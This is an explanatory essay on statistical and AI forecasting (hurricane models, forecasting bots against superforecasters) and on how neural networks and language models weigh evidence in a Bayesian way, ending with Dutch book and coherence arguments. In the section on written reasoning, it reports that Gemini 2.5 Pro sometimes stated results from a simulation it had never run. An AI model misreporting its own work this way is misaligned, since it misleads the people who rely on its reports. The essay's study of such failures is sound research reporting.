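The formulas in these studies combined two, 21 or 30 named facts. In most of the comparisons, the expert's conclusion was the one that nobody could fully explain. The studies therefore support fixed rules over informal impressions, but they provide hardly any evidence about machines that combine millions of weak signals. Weather forecasting is a better test.

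Traditional weather models divide the atmosphere into boxes and use the laws of physics to calculate how air, heat and moisture will move between them. A learned weather model is a neural network that developers train on decades of past weather, without having to program in the laws of physics. It takes in the present state of the atmosphere as millions of numbers and produces the likely state a few hours later. The model then uses that output as its next input, and repeating this step extends the forecast to a week or more. For its hurricane model, Google DeepMind also used records of nearly 5,000 past tropical cyclones.

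The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025 and ranks Google DeepMind's among its best tools, as Agence France-Presse reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). On average, the model's three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Hurricane specialist Michael Lowry reported in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) that, up to early September of the 2026 season, the model had predicted storms' paths more accurately than the center's official forecasts, by as much as 30% at five days, and their strength about as accurately. Part of one season is a small sample of storms, however. The official forecasters can consult the model before they decide, so they are in much the same position as Goldberg's judges.

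The center's forecasters also use their own judgment when they interpret the model's output. In October 2025, forecaster Philippe Papin wrote that about 40 of the model's 50 simulations showed a storm called Melissa becoming a Category 5 hurricane, the strongest kind. Because the storm's path was still uncertain, he forecast Category 4 and said Category 5 was possible. Melissa struck Jamaica as a Category 5 hurricane a few days later. One storm can't show whether his caution was a mistake, since a forecaster who always accepted the most alarming simulations would often be wrong.

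Learned models have done worse than a physics-based model when the weather has no precedent. *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang et al., 2025) compared several learned models, including Google DeepMind's GraphCast, with the physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The physics-based model made smaller errors on record heat, cold and wind at nearly every lead time. The learned models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be, and their errors grew as temperatures went further beyond the old record. A heatwave hotter than any in the training data is rather like the professor's broken leg, except that the laws of physics, which apply just as well to temperatures nobody has measured, take the place of common sense.

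Zhang and colleagues tested models that are now several years old, and newer ones may do better. Sun and colleagues examined the difficulty more precisely in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025). When they removed every storm of Category 3 or above from a learned model's training data, it could no longer forecast Category 5 storms. When they removed the strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model could still forecast them there to some extent, evidently because it had learned from strong storms elsewhere. The model therefore needed to have seen similar storms, though they could be from a different ocean.

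### Forecasting world events

Elections and wars offer far fewer similar cases than the weather does. Superforecasters, people with exceptional records at putting probabilities on such events, set the human standard. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues first identified them in a forecasting tournament in the 2010s. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares them with AI systems. It has two kinds of question: dataset questions, about how a published series of figures, such as a share price, will change, and market questions, taken from prediction platforms where people bet or vote on events.

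*AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on one AI system, describes results on ForecastBench that were statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters. But on the main leaderboard, superforecasters kept a lead into 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the superforecasters' Brier score was still 0.017 better, a gap equal to about a year's progress for the AI systems. The institute expected the AI systems to catch up around November.

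The models needed less time than that. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* came out in July 2026. The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large 41% of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. Cassi's system was also the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. On an early leaderboard for dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters.

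A high p-value doesn't prove equality, since a test with too few questions would also miss a real difference. The institute points out that the confidence intervals of many entries overlap widely, which fits parity better than an AI lead. It last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and the newest systems answered none of the same questions. The comparison therefore depends on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty that becomes less reliable over time.

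Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* emphasizes that gap. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but several of its objections are reasonable. The superforecasters of 2024 worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although they normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers as news comes in. Many of the questions were also easier to look up than those that governments and companies pay to have answered. Even some market questions, such as whether Lionel Messi would score more World Cup goals than Cristiano Ronaldo, depended on records in a sports database.

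One objection is that an AI system may just be repeating the market. ForecastBench gives entrants the current market price for some questions, and the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis from August 2026, reports that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse than the price they were given, and that none demonstrably beat it. On those questions, a high score may reflect the judgment of the people who set the price more than the ability of the system. The price combines many people's opinions, only some of them carefully reasoned.

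Metaculus, a forecasting platform, has professionals and AI bots answer the same new questions, so the human baseline is not out of date. In the second quarter of 2025, its professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by about 20 points a question, on a scale where 0 means equal skill. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that the lead had fallen to 1.25 points by spring 2026 (the 95% confidence interval runs from a lead of 4.87 for the professionals to a lead of 2.37 for the bots). Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a lead of 0.26 points that summer (p = 0.935). Good Judgment had cited the professionals' wins "by a large margin" in every quarterly contest, but the 2026 results no longer support that description.

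Four of the ten professionals individually outscored every bot in the summer contest. A team of all 274 bots scored 12.08 points below the professionals, far worse than the team of ten bots. Adding forecasters helps when each one knows something the others don't. Most of the bots probably relied on the same few language models and the same news, so adding the weaker ones brought in more errors than information.

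Bots have also done well in open competition. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander) reports that a bot from the company Preseen came third, behind two humans, in a Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest of about fifty questions. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August a different bot was leading the summer edition, and bots held three of the top five places. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, had thought a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

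These results support unexplained aggregation less than they might seem to, because the systems spend much of their effort gathering evidence that people can read. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, writes search queries, and keeps only relevant, recent material. Several models then make forecasts, and another language model examines their reasoning before it gives a final number. Torchcast, whose entries led the early leaderboard in July, also told the institute that its system gathers relevant evidence and produces several perspectives on a question before it estimates a probability. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) includes the written reasoning of three companies' systems alongside their forecasts.

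Such reasoning may leave out much of what influenced the forecast, but other people can still use it. When the *Financial Times* tested an AI system on decisions about US interest rates, the system did about as well as the market. The journalists could see from the system's written rationale for one meeting that it had relied heavily on market-based trackers, which a probability alone would not have shown.

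### Where similar cases run out

Statistical methods have done best where there were many similar cases to learn from and the outcomes were soon known. A weather model makes a forecast every few hours, and its developers know within days how accurate it was. Parole boards have thousands of old files. Forecasting questions are less alike, but developers can still test bots on hundreds of them a season. This kind of feedback lets developers discover that a signal is worthless or a system is overconfident, even if nobody can say what each signal means.

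Both kinds of forecaster have trouble when there are few similar cases to compare. AI systems now match the best humans on ordinary questions, but Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, describes a test about a year earlier in which they did significantly worse on conditional ones, such as how a Democratic election victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. The experts Alexander spoke to thought AI systems were still behind top superforecasters on these. Finding out whether the victory would cause the crash is even harder, because researchers can't rerun history with a different election result. The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can create many similar cases by reloading a saved position, changing exactly one thing and playing on.

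AI itself has been especially hard to predict. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the famous Millennium Problems in mathematics before the end of the year. Alexander counts this among the forecasts that underestimated AI's progress. One such forecast doesn't prove poor judgment, since events with a 5% chance do happen, but Alexander reports that forecasters have made the same kind of mistake every year.

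A new fact should override a good statistical prediction if the fact is reliable and we understand its effect from a source other than the statistics. The broken leg meets both conditions. The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023 met only the first, because the bank had certainly failed but nobody could be sure how the US Federal Reserve would respond. Many traders thought it met both and bet heavily that the Federal Reserve would stop raising interest rates. According to Good Judgment, its superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts because the Federal Reserve had given no sign of changing course, and they were right.

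Language models blur the old division between formulas and experts. The sociologist's equation had no variable for a broken leg, but a language model given messages in which the professor mentioned the accident could infer that he would probably stay home. It might also find reasons for exceptions that weren't justified. Researchers could test this by repeating Goldberg's experiment with a language model in place of the judges and counting how many of its corrections to a good formula were right.

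## Is adding up weak signals a different thing from weighing evidence?

Adding up weak signals can be a way of weighing evidence, even though a machine that adds up a million faint signals may seem to be doing something different from a detective who weighs a few telling facts. When Turing named the ban, a unit for measuring the weight of evidence, he needed it for adding up faint signals.

He and Good worked at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre. One task there was to work out how two German naval messages overlapped, meaning where the Enigma cipher machine had gone through the same series of positions for both. The codebreakers slid one message along the other and counted the places where both had the same letter. At the correct alignment, letters match about one time in 17, because German uses some letters much more than others. At a wrong alignment they match about one time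 in 26, as random letters would. The likelihood ratio of a match is therefore 26/17, or about 1.8 decibans. A mismatch has a ratio of (16/17)/(25/26) and subtracts about 0.09 decibans. No single letter identifies the correct alignment, but if two messages overlap by 300 letters and 20 of them match, the total is about 11 decibans, a factor of 12 in favour of that alignment. The real scoring also gave extra credit for runs of matches, since neighbouring letters in German are not independent.

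### A weighted sum that obeys Bayes' rule

A logistic unit in a neural network computes z, the weighted sum of its inputs, and then outputs σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which is always between 0 and 1. Under the right conditions, this output is exactly the probability that Bayes' rule gives.

Take a claim H and a number of signals, each of which is either present (xᵢ = 1) or absent (xᵢ = 0). Signal i appears with probability pᵢ if H is true and qᵢ if H is false. If the signals are independent given whether H is true or false, their likelihood ratios multiply, so the logarithms add:

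log O(H | x) = log O(H) + the sum of the log likelihood ratios of all the signals

A signal that is present contributes log(pᵢ/qᵢ), and one that is absent contributes log[(1 − pᵢ)/(1 − qᵢ)]. To turn this into a weighted sum, start as if every signal were absent and add a correction for each one that is present:

b = log O(H) + Σ log[(1 − pᵢ)/(1 − qᵢ)]

wᵢ = log(pᵢ/qᵢ) − log[(1 − pᵢ)/(1 − qᵢ)]

z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … = log O(H | x)

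The total z is now the logarithm of the odds, so the odds are e^z. A probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds, which here is e^z/(1 + e^z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) = σ(z). The squashing function therefore only converts log odds into a probability. If a signal is so rare that its absence means almost nothing, the second part of wᵢ is close to zero, and wᵢ is almost exactly the signal's weight of evidence.

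Any probability between 0 and 1 is σ of some number, so a network that ends in a logistic unit may still weigh its evidence badly and produce the wrong z. Training pushes z towards the right value. A common penalty for a prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If H is true in a fraction p of cases that look alike, the average penalty for answering q is −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q). Its slope is −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only when q equals p, where the penalty is lowest. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) gives a general version of this result, in which the predictor with the lowest average penalty follows Bayes' rule. The proof assumes unlimited data and a network that can represent any function, so it doesn't guarantee that a real network will learn to follow Bayes' rule.

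### A hundred signs that persuade nobody

Suppose 1% of people have a disease, and a patient shows 100 independent signs of it, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.05. One sign raises the probability from 1% to 1.05%. Ten raise it to 1.6%. All 100 multiply the odds by 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131, so the odds go from 1:99 to 131:99 and the probability rises to 57%. In decibans, the prior is −20 and each sign adds 0.21, so all 100 bring the total to just over 1.

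The signs in this example are still itemised evidence. Each has a name and a weight, and a doctor could read out the whole list. But she could not have worked out the weights by intuition. If the ratios were 1.04, the probability would be 34%, and if they were 1.06, it would be 77%. Nobody can sense the difference between those ratios, but a very large set of records can reveal it. The total would also be far too high if the signs merely repeated the same information.

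Separate items of evidence disappear only when the network has more layers. The last unit may still add up log odds, but that unit's inputs are the outputs of other units, most of which don't correspond to anything a doctor has a word for. No derivation guarantees that the sum will be right, so researchers have to compare the network's answers with the correct ones.

### Weighted sums in the brain

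Neuroscientists have made a similar comparison in animals. For *Probabilistic reasoning by neurons*, Yang and Shadlen (2007) trained two rhesus monkeys to choose between a red and a green target after seeing four shapes, one at a time. Each of the ten possible shapes had a fixed weight that raised or lowered the odds of a reward at the red target. Shadlen's (2007) lecture slides give the weights in bans. Eight ran from −0.9 to 0.9, and the other two were infinite, one for each colour. If the four shapes had weights of 0.9, −0.9, 0.7 and −0.9, the sum was −0.2, so the reward had a 39% chance of being at the red target and a 61% chance of being at the green one.

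The monkeys never saw the weights, but Yang and Shadlen estimated from the monkeys' choices how much each shape swayed them. The estimates resembled the true weights, though neither monkey had learned them perfectly and one was clearly better than the other. The researchers also recorded 64 neurons in the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain. The neurons' firing rates rose and fell with the running total as each shape appeared.

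Recordings from one neuron at a time have to be averaged over many decisions, and a smooth average can hide what happens in any single decision. *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision* avoids this problem by recording from hundreds of parietal neurons at once in monkeys judging which way a cloud of dots was moving. A weighted sum of the neurons' activity drifted with the evidence and also wandered at random, and it helped to account for when and how the monkey chose. *The parieto-occipital cortex is a candidate neural substrate for the human ability* reports that activity in one region of the human brain rises with the person's own estimate of a probability, expressed as log odds, though brain scans of this kind show only a correlation.

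A monkey that has learned how much weight each shape carries responds to the evidence in roughly the right proportions. It can't tell anyone what it has learned, and it needn't have the idea that the shapes are evidence. The experiment doesn't show how brains handle evidence that nobody has divided into ten shapes with fixed weights.

### Looking for beliefs inside a transformer

Language models are transformers, a type of network that reads a sequence of symbols and can draw on any earlier position through a mechanism called attention. Predicting the next symbol can require much inference. Suppose a source produces a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats this forever. A listener who tunes in at an unknown point should give 0 and 1 equal chances. If the first digit is 0, it is twice as likely to be the fixed 0 as a random digit, so the next digit is 1 with probability 2/3. If a 1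 follows, the listener knows that a random digit comes next. She gives 0 and 1 equal chances again, as she did at the start, but she now knows where she is in the pattern.

Her probabilities for each position in the pattern are called her belief state. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sources of this general kind and looked for the belief states in the numbers that pass between a network's layers. One source had three hidden states, and its possible belief states form a fractal when plotted inside a triangle. The researchers used linear regression, which finds the best weighted sums, to turn 64 numbers inside the network into three probabilities, and the same fractal appeared. It still appeared when they fitted the regression to a fifth of the data and tested it on the rest, but it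 collapsed to a point when they shuffled which belief state went with which input.

Another source had 36 belief states, many of which lead to the same forecast for the next symbol. The network was trained only to predict the next symbol, but it still kept these states apart, preserving distinctions that would matter later. Distances between its internal states closely matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) and matched distances between forecasts much less well (R² = 0.31).

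Information that a researcher can find in a network may not affect what the network does. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examined this with a language model that recommends flights. In each of five rounds, the model sees three flights, recommends one and then learns which the customer preferred, so it can gradually work out how much the customer cares about things like price and number of stops. One version was trained on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian, including its mistakes, and another on the customers' true choices. The first agreed with the ideal Bayesian 84% of the time and the second 69%, where guessing would give 33%. Training on recommendations that the evidence supports may help because the customer's true choice is often impossible to infer early in a conversation.

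The researchers could read beliefs about the customer from the model's middle layers. Inserting a different belief there changed the model's recommendations somewhat, but no single layer or position accounted for the whole effect. So the model used its beliefs at least partly in a form spread across the network.

### How close to exact?

Nobody knows the correct probabilities for ordinary text, so Agarwal and colleagues built artificial tasks in which they could calculate them. In one, a secret code pairs each number from 1 to 20 with a partner from the same range, and no two numbers share a partner. The network receives some of the pairs and has to predict the partner of a new number. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such codes and each sequence uses a fresh one, so the network can't memorise them. After k pairs, 20 − k partners remain and all are equally likely, so the uncertainty is log₂(20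 − k) bits. (Sixteen equally likely answers make 4 bits, and eight make 3.) In another task, the network receives symbols from a source with five hidden states. Each sequence has its own source and opens with a description of it.

Agarwal and colleagues give the transformers' accuracy as 0.001 to 0.0001 bits in their abstract, but their detailed results are a little more spread out. The network's uncertainty differed from the correct value by an average of 0.003 bits in the code task and 0.000075 bits in the hidden-state task. Two different sets of probabilities can be equally uncertain, so the researchers also compared the probabilities themselves. The largest gap between the network and Bayes' rule for any group of answers averaged about 2.7 percentage points for a new number in the code task and 1.8 in the hidden-state task. The match is very good, though not as close as the figures in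 bits suggest.

The hidden-state task is the better test of weighing weak signals because each symbol makes some states more likely and others less, while each pair in the code task rules out one answer. The network designs that Agarwal and colleagues compared also differed in how well they did the two tasks. The table gives their average error in bits. The transformer in the hidden-state column is not the one they had tuned for that task, so its error is larger than the figure above.

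| Network | Secret code | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 |
| Mamba (a newer design that keeps a running summary) | 0.010 | 0.024 |
| LSTM (an older design that keeps a running summary) | 0.009 | 0.41 |
| Plain layers of units | 1.85 | 0.40 |

The plain network received the whole sequence at once and had about as many parameters as the transformer, but its training did not lead it to the right sums. So adding up weak signals can be a way of weighing evidence, but it isn't automatically one.

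A network can also appear to follow Bayes' rule on sequences of familiar length but fail on longer ones. The researchers disabled attention in the top two layers of one transformer. Its error was still under 0.002 bits on sequences of 20 symbols, the length it had trained on. At 50 symbols its error was 1.79 bits, compared with 0.029 for the complete transformer.

These transformers had fewer than three million adjustable numbers. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, studied general-purpose language models with seven to nine billion. They filled the model's input with example answers from a particular character, such as someone who thinks life has no meaning, and measured how likely the model was to answer the next question in the same spirit. The probability rose slowly, then quickly, and then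 levelled off. After N examples, the log odds followed the formula

log O = b + γN^(1−α)

where b is the model's initial leaning, γ is the strength of the examples and α is a discount for repetition. Predictions from a slightly longer version of this formula had a correlation of 0.98 with the behaviour of the models on data that the researchers had held back. The S-shaped curve is the logistic function again.

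If the examples were independent and each counted in full, α would be zero. It was greater than zero, so each new example added less than the one before. With an α of 0.5, 100 examples would count ten times as much as one. The model may have failed to use all the evidence, or it may have sensibly discounted examples that mostly repeated one another. The formula also describes averages over many inputs, and the model was inferring which character to play, which is a different task from deciding whether a claim is true.

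### Predictions that break the rules

Bayesian updating must obey certain rules whatever the evidence is, so researchers can catch violations without knowing the correct answer. One rule, called the martingale property, is that people should not expect new evidence to raise or lower their belief on average. In the earlier screening example, the test comes back positive about 2.5% of the time and raises a patient's chance of disease from 0.5% to 20%. Otherwise the chance falls to almost nothing. The average of the two results, weighted by how often they happen, is still 0.5%. If the patient expected the test to make her more worried on average, she should already be more worried. *Martingale Score* (2025) uses this property to test for entrenched beliefs, by measuring how well a model's starting opinion predicts the direction in which that opinion will move.

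Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, applied the rule to now-old models, including Llama 2 and GPT-4. In a drug trial with results for 50 of its 100 patients, a language model can predict the next patient's result directly, or it can invent results for some other patients first. The second prediction, averaged over many repetitions, should match the first, because invented results add no information about the drug. In simpler versions of this set-up, the models mostly passed when they invented a few results, but their predictions drifted when they invented many. Falck and colleagues concluded that the models were not Bayesian.

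In a newer experiment, reported in *From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3.1-8B answered the same multiple-choice question repeatedly with its earlier answers in view. This time the drift came at the start, with its probabilities shifting over roughly the first five answers and then settling. The model was in effect updating on its own answers as if they were new evidence. Stable probabilities are necessary for the martingale property but don't prove it.

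In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that language models break the rules of Bayesian reasoning and ask how much worse their predictions are as a result. Transformers' predictions depend on the order of independent observations, which should make no difference. But after 256 observations from a source like a biased coin, predictions by two Qwen2.5 models, lightly adjusted so that they never ruled anything out, were only 0.01 to 0.02 bits worse than exact Bayesian ones (a fair coin toss carries one bit). The gap was larger when a model had to continue a series of paired numbers, at 0.39 bits after 25 pairs and 0.13 after 100.

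I think this is the right way to frame the dispute, because a small departure from exact updating might hardly matter to people who use the predictions. The drift that Falck and colleagues found is still a problem, since small errors at each step can build up over a long series.

Recent models do much better on a related rule, the law of total probability. If a news source is careful with probability 0.7, and its reports are true 90% of the time if it is careful and 50% if it isn't, then a report is true with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.78. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) asked seven models for each part of such sums in a separate conversation, so that they couldn't adjust one answer to fit another. On average, the direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the sums calculated from their other answers by 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5,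 a smaller model, was off by the equivalent of about 9 points for a probability near 50%. When the question gave every number in a simple calculation, all seven were almost perfectly consistent. They had more trouble with descriptions such as "usually" and with claims that depended on several others.

A model can be consistent and still be wrong. GPT-6.1 Sol's answers differed from the true probabilities by the equivalent of about 8 percentage points near 50%, although some of that error is unavoidable when the evidence is a word like "usually". In all seven models, the more inconsistent answers tended to be further from the truth, so inconsistency was still a useful warning.

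### When a model writes the calculation down

Most of these experiments leave out reasoning in words before answering, which language models now do routinely. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) measured the difference this reasoning makes. They invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments, and told the models exactly how likely each result was for each class. The models chose experiments, saw the results and stated a probability for every class.

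The five models that answered without reasoning first all updated badly. On average, an ideal Bayesian's final probability for the true class was more than 30 percentage points higher than theirs. The newer models often picked the right class but were much too confident or not confident enough. When three of the models could reason first, their probabilities were nearly exact, and one of them, Gemma-4-31B, identified proteins as well as the ideal Bayesian. Most of the remaining mistakes were arithmetic slips.

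In a harder version, the likelihoods had no exact formula, so the models needed to run a simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified this need without a hint, but it had no way to run a simulation and sometimes reported results from one it had not run. Once it could write and run code, it came close to the correct probabilities.

Filbry and colleagues also looked for Dutch books, which are sets of bets that lose money whatever happens. Someone who gives two teams chances of 60% and 50% of winning the same final should be willing to pay 1.10 for a pair of bets that together return exactly 1. When the models answered related questions in separate conversations, the researchers could construct such bets in more than half of the scenarios for almost every model and rule. Within a single conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma-4-31B. The models could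 evidently apply the rules of probability to answers already in the conversation, but did not carry a fixed set of beliefs from one conversation to the next.

These results complicate the idea that separate pieces of evidence are a crutch. The models weighed evidence accurately when they itemised it, writing down each result, looking up its likelihood and multiplying, but did badly when they had to go straight from the evidence to a conclusion. The comparison favours written reasoning, though, because the problems supplied all the numbers the calculation needed. A larger model might also manage the same updates in a single step, since these models were modest in size. Agarwal and colleagues' transformers did so at most a thousandth of the size, but only after training on millions of examples of one kind of problem.

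A system can therefore weigh evidence without itemising it if its training has prepared it for that kind of problem. So far researchers have shown that the result is almost exactly right only for small networks on artificial tasks, because only there can they calculate the right answer. A network that reads a million patient records may weigh them just as well, but its developers have no correct posterior to compare its answer with, so they can only check its predictions against what later happens to the patients.

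## Must any capable agent respond to evidence and keep its confidence calibrated?

Some networks weigh evidence almost exactly as Bayes' rule requires, but it doesn't follow that a superhuman AI would have to. Experiments can only cover systems that someone has already built. Philosophers and mathematicians have tried to prove something more general. They start from what a capable agent does, such as avoiding needless losses or reaching distant goals, and work out what this requires of its beliefs. (An agent is anything that chooses actions to bring about results.)

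### Bets that lose whatever happens

The oldest of these arguments uses Dutch books, sets of bets that guarantee a loss, which also exposed inconsistent answers from language models. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone is 51% confident that a claim is true and also 51% confident that it is false. Suppose she will pay 51 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the claim is true, and the same for one worth a dollar if it is false. Exactly one ticket pays, so if she buys both for $1.02 she is certain to lose two cents.

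If someone's betting prices break the rules of probability, a clever bookmaker can construct a Dutch book against her, which is a set of bets that guarantees she loses money. No finite set of bets at her prices guarantees a loss if those prices obey the rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains both theorems and gives several reasons why they don't settle whether a capable agent must obey the rules. The bettor can refuse to bet, or may never meet a clever bookmaker. A foolish one might pay her $1.02 for a pair of tickets of which exactly one will pay out $1, which would give her a certain profit. There can also be good reasons why prices don't add up. Someone with four dollars who needs two for the bus might accept either of two $2 bets, but not both.

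The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey gave a better reason to care about Dutch books. The woman in the example values the pair of tickets at $1.02, although together they are worth exactly $1. Her choices therefore depend on how her options are described, which is a defect even if no bookmaker ever exploits it. An agent can't avoid the problem by refusing to gamble, because most actions are bets of a kind. For example, going to the station is in effect a bet that the train will run.

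A person can obey the rules of probability without having any evidence. Someone who is 99% sure that the moon is made of cheese, and 1% sure that it isn't, has coherent beliefs.

A related argument covers changes of mind. Bayesians hold that someone who learns E should become as confident in H as she previously was in H given E, a rule called conditionalization. Suppose a doctor thinks that a positive test would mean a 20% chance of disease, but would in fact jump to 50% if the test came back positive. Before the test, a bookmaker pays her $20 for her promise to pay him $100 if the patient is ill, and they agree to cancel the deal if the test is negative. If it is positive, he sells the promise back to her for $50. She has then lost $30, whether or not the patient is ill. With a small side bet on the test result, he can ensure that she also loses if it is negative.

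This argument assumes that the bookmaker knows in advance how she will react. It also needs assumptions about what evidence might arrive, as J. Dmitri Gallow points out in a 2019 paper listed on PhilArchive. More importantly, it compares her new opinion only with her earlier ones, so a coherent agent can respond to evidence and still move further from the truth. For example, someone who believes that fossils are more probable if the Earth is young can follow the rule perfectly and grow more confident that the Earth is young with every fossil.

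### Opinions that are certain to score worse

Even when no money is involved, an incoherent set of opinions can be less accurate than another set whatever the facts turn out to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) gives the example of someone who assigns 60% to a claim and 60% to its denial. Whichever is true, her squared errors are 0.16 and 0.36, an average of 0.26. If she had assigned 50% to each, the average would have been 0.25 either way. A theorem shows that for every set of opinions that breaks the rules of probability, some set that obeys them scores better in every possible case. It also shows that no alternative scores better in every case than a set that obeys the rules.

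Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson raised an objection that shows how little this has to do with evidence. Suppose someone knows that a trick coin has a 70% chance of landing heads. She assigns 70% to heads but carelessly assigns 60% to tails. The obvious correction is to lower tails to 30%, but that would worsen her score if the coin landed tails. The only coherent opinions certain to improve her score assign heads between about 53% and 57%, so to guarantee an improvement she would have to give up the one opinion that fits her evidence. The theorem proves that she has made a mistake, but she needs her knowledge of the coin to tell which opinion to correct.

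The theorem also assumes that her opinion doesn't affect the outcome, which isn't true of every forecast. If enough people believe a prediction that a bank will fail, they may withdraw their money and make it fail.

### Do coherent beliefs require a single scale of value?

Many writers on AI safety take arguments of this kind much further and conclude that a sufficiently advanced AI will act as if it were maximising expected utility. Expected utility is the average value of an action's possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Their usual reason is that any other agent would sometimes choose an option that is worse by its own standards. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), objects that none of the theorems people cite proves this.

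The best-known theorem, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proves that an agent can be described as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms. It doesn't prove that an agent loses anything by violating them. Dutch book theorems are about losses, but they constrain degrees of belief rather than preferences.

Thornley focuses on the axiom of completeness, which requires an agent, given any two options, to prefer one or be indifferent between them. Suppose someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it. If she still has no preference after the dollar is added, she isn't indifferent but has a gap in her preferences.

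With such gaps, she could be exploited through a series of trades, but nothing forces her to make them all. She might swap the egg for the album and then the album for the egg minus a dollar, since she has no preference at either step, and end up a dollar worse off. To avoid this, Thornley proposes that she never choose an option worse than one she has already turned down. She can follow this policy without acting against any of her preferences, provided that she knows which trades are coming and can plan ahead. *Let's look for coherence theorems*, a reply to the post, makes the disputed claim more precise and proves it false in general.

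The objection seems right, and it doesn't undermine the betting arguments about belief. But beliefs can have gaps too. Someone might give a claim a range of probabilities, from 40% to 60%. She would then pay at most 40 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the claim is true, and sell that ticket for no less than 60 cents. No bookmaker can construct a Dutch book from those prices, because tickets for and against the claim would together cost her at most 80 cents, and one of them would pay a dollar. A capable agent could therefore avoid guaranteed losses without having an exact degree of belief in everything.

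### Honest forecasts and informed ones

A forecaster's confidence is useful only if it means something, so scoring rules should reward her for stating what she really believes. A scoring rule is strictly proper if this is the only way to expect the best score. Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of rain is p and announces x. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, her expected score is

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x²

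The slope of this expression is 2(x − p), so her expected score is lowest, and therefore best, when x equals p. If she believes 70%, she expects to score 0.21 by announcing 70% and 0.25 by announcing 90%.

Some reasonable-looking rules don't have this property. If the penalty were the plain distance between forecast and outcome, she would expect a penalty of 0.42 for an honest forecast of 70% and only 0.30 for a dishonest forecast of 100%. Training an AI with that penalty would teach it to exaggerate its confidence.

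Honesty and calibration are not enough to make forecasts good. The forecaster described earlier, who announces a 30% chance of rain every day, is perfectly calibrated but has a Brier score of 0.21. Suppose her colleague can sort the days into two groups, announcing 10% for three quarters of them and 90% for the rest, and that it rains at those rates. It still rains on 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30 of all days, and the colleague is just as well calibrated, but her score is better, at 0.09.

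A short calculation shows where the improvement comes from. On the days when a calibrated forecaster announces f, her average score is f(1 − f). Averaged over all days, this comes to

Brier score = r(1 − r) − variance of the forecasts

where r is how often it rains. Here the variance is 0.12, and 0.21 − 0.12 is 0.09. So a calibrated forecaster can improve her score only by varying her forecasts more, and she can't stay calibrated if she varies them at random. If the colleague had chosen her 90% days by drawing lots, it would have rained on only 30% of them, and her score would have been 0.33. To do better than the first forecaster, she needs something that differs between wet days and dry ones, such as air pressure. This is the simplest proof that good prediction requires evidence, and it applies to any forecaster, whether or not she has a concept of evidence.

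Whether a capable agent must be calibrated is less clear. Suppose carrying an umbrella is as bad as losing $1 and getting soaked is as bad as losing $4. Carrying one is then worthwhile if the chance of rain is above 25%. The first forecaster carries an umbrella every day, which costs $1 a day. The colleague carries one only on her 90% days and gets wet on a tenth of the others, which costs her an average of 55 cents a day. If she said 60% instead of 90%, she would be badly calibrated but would still carry an umbrella on the same days.

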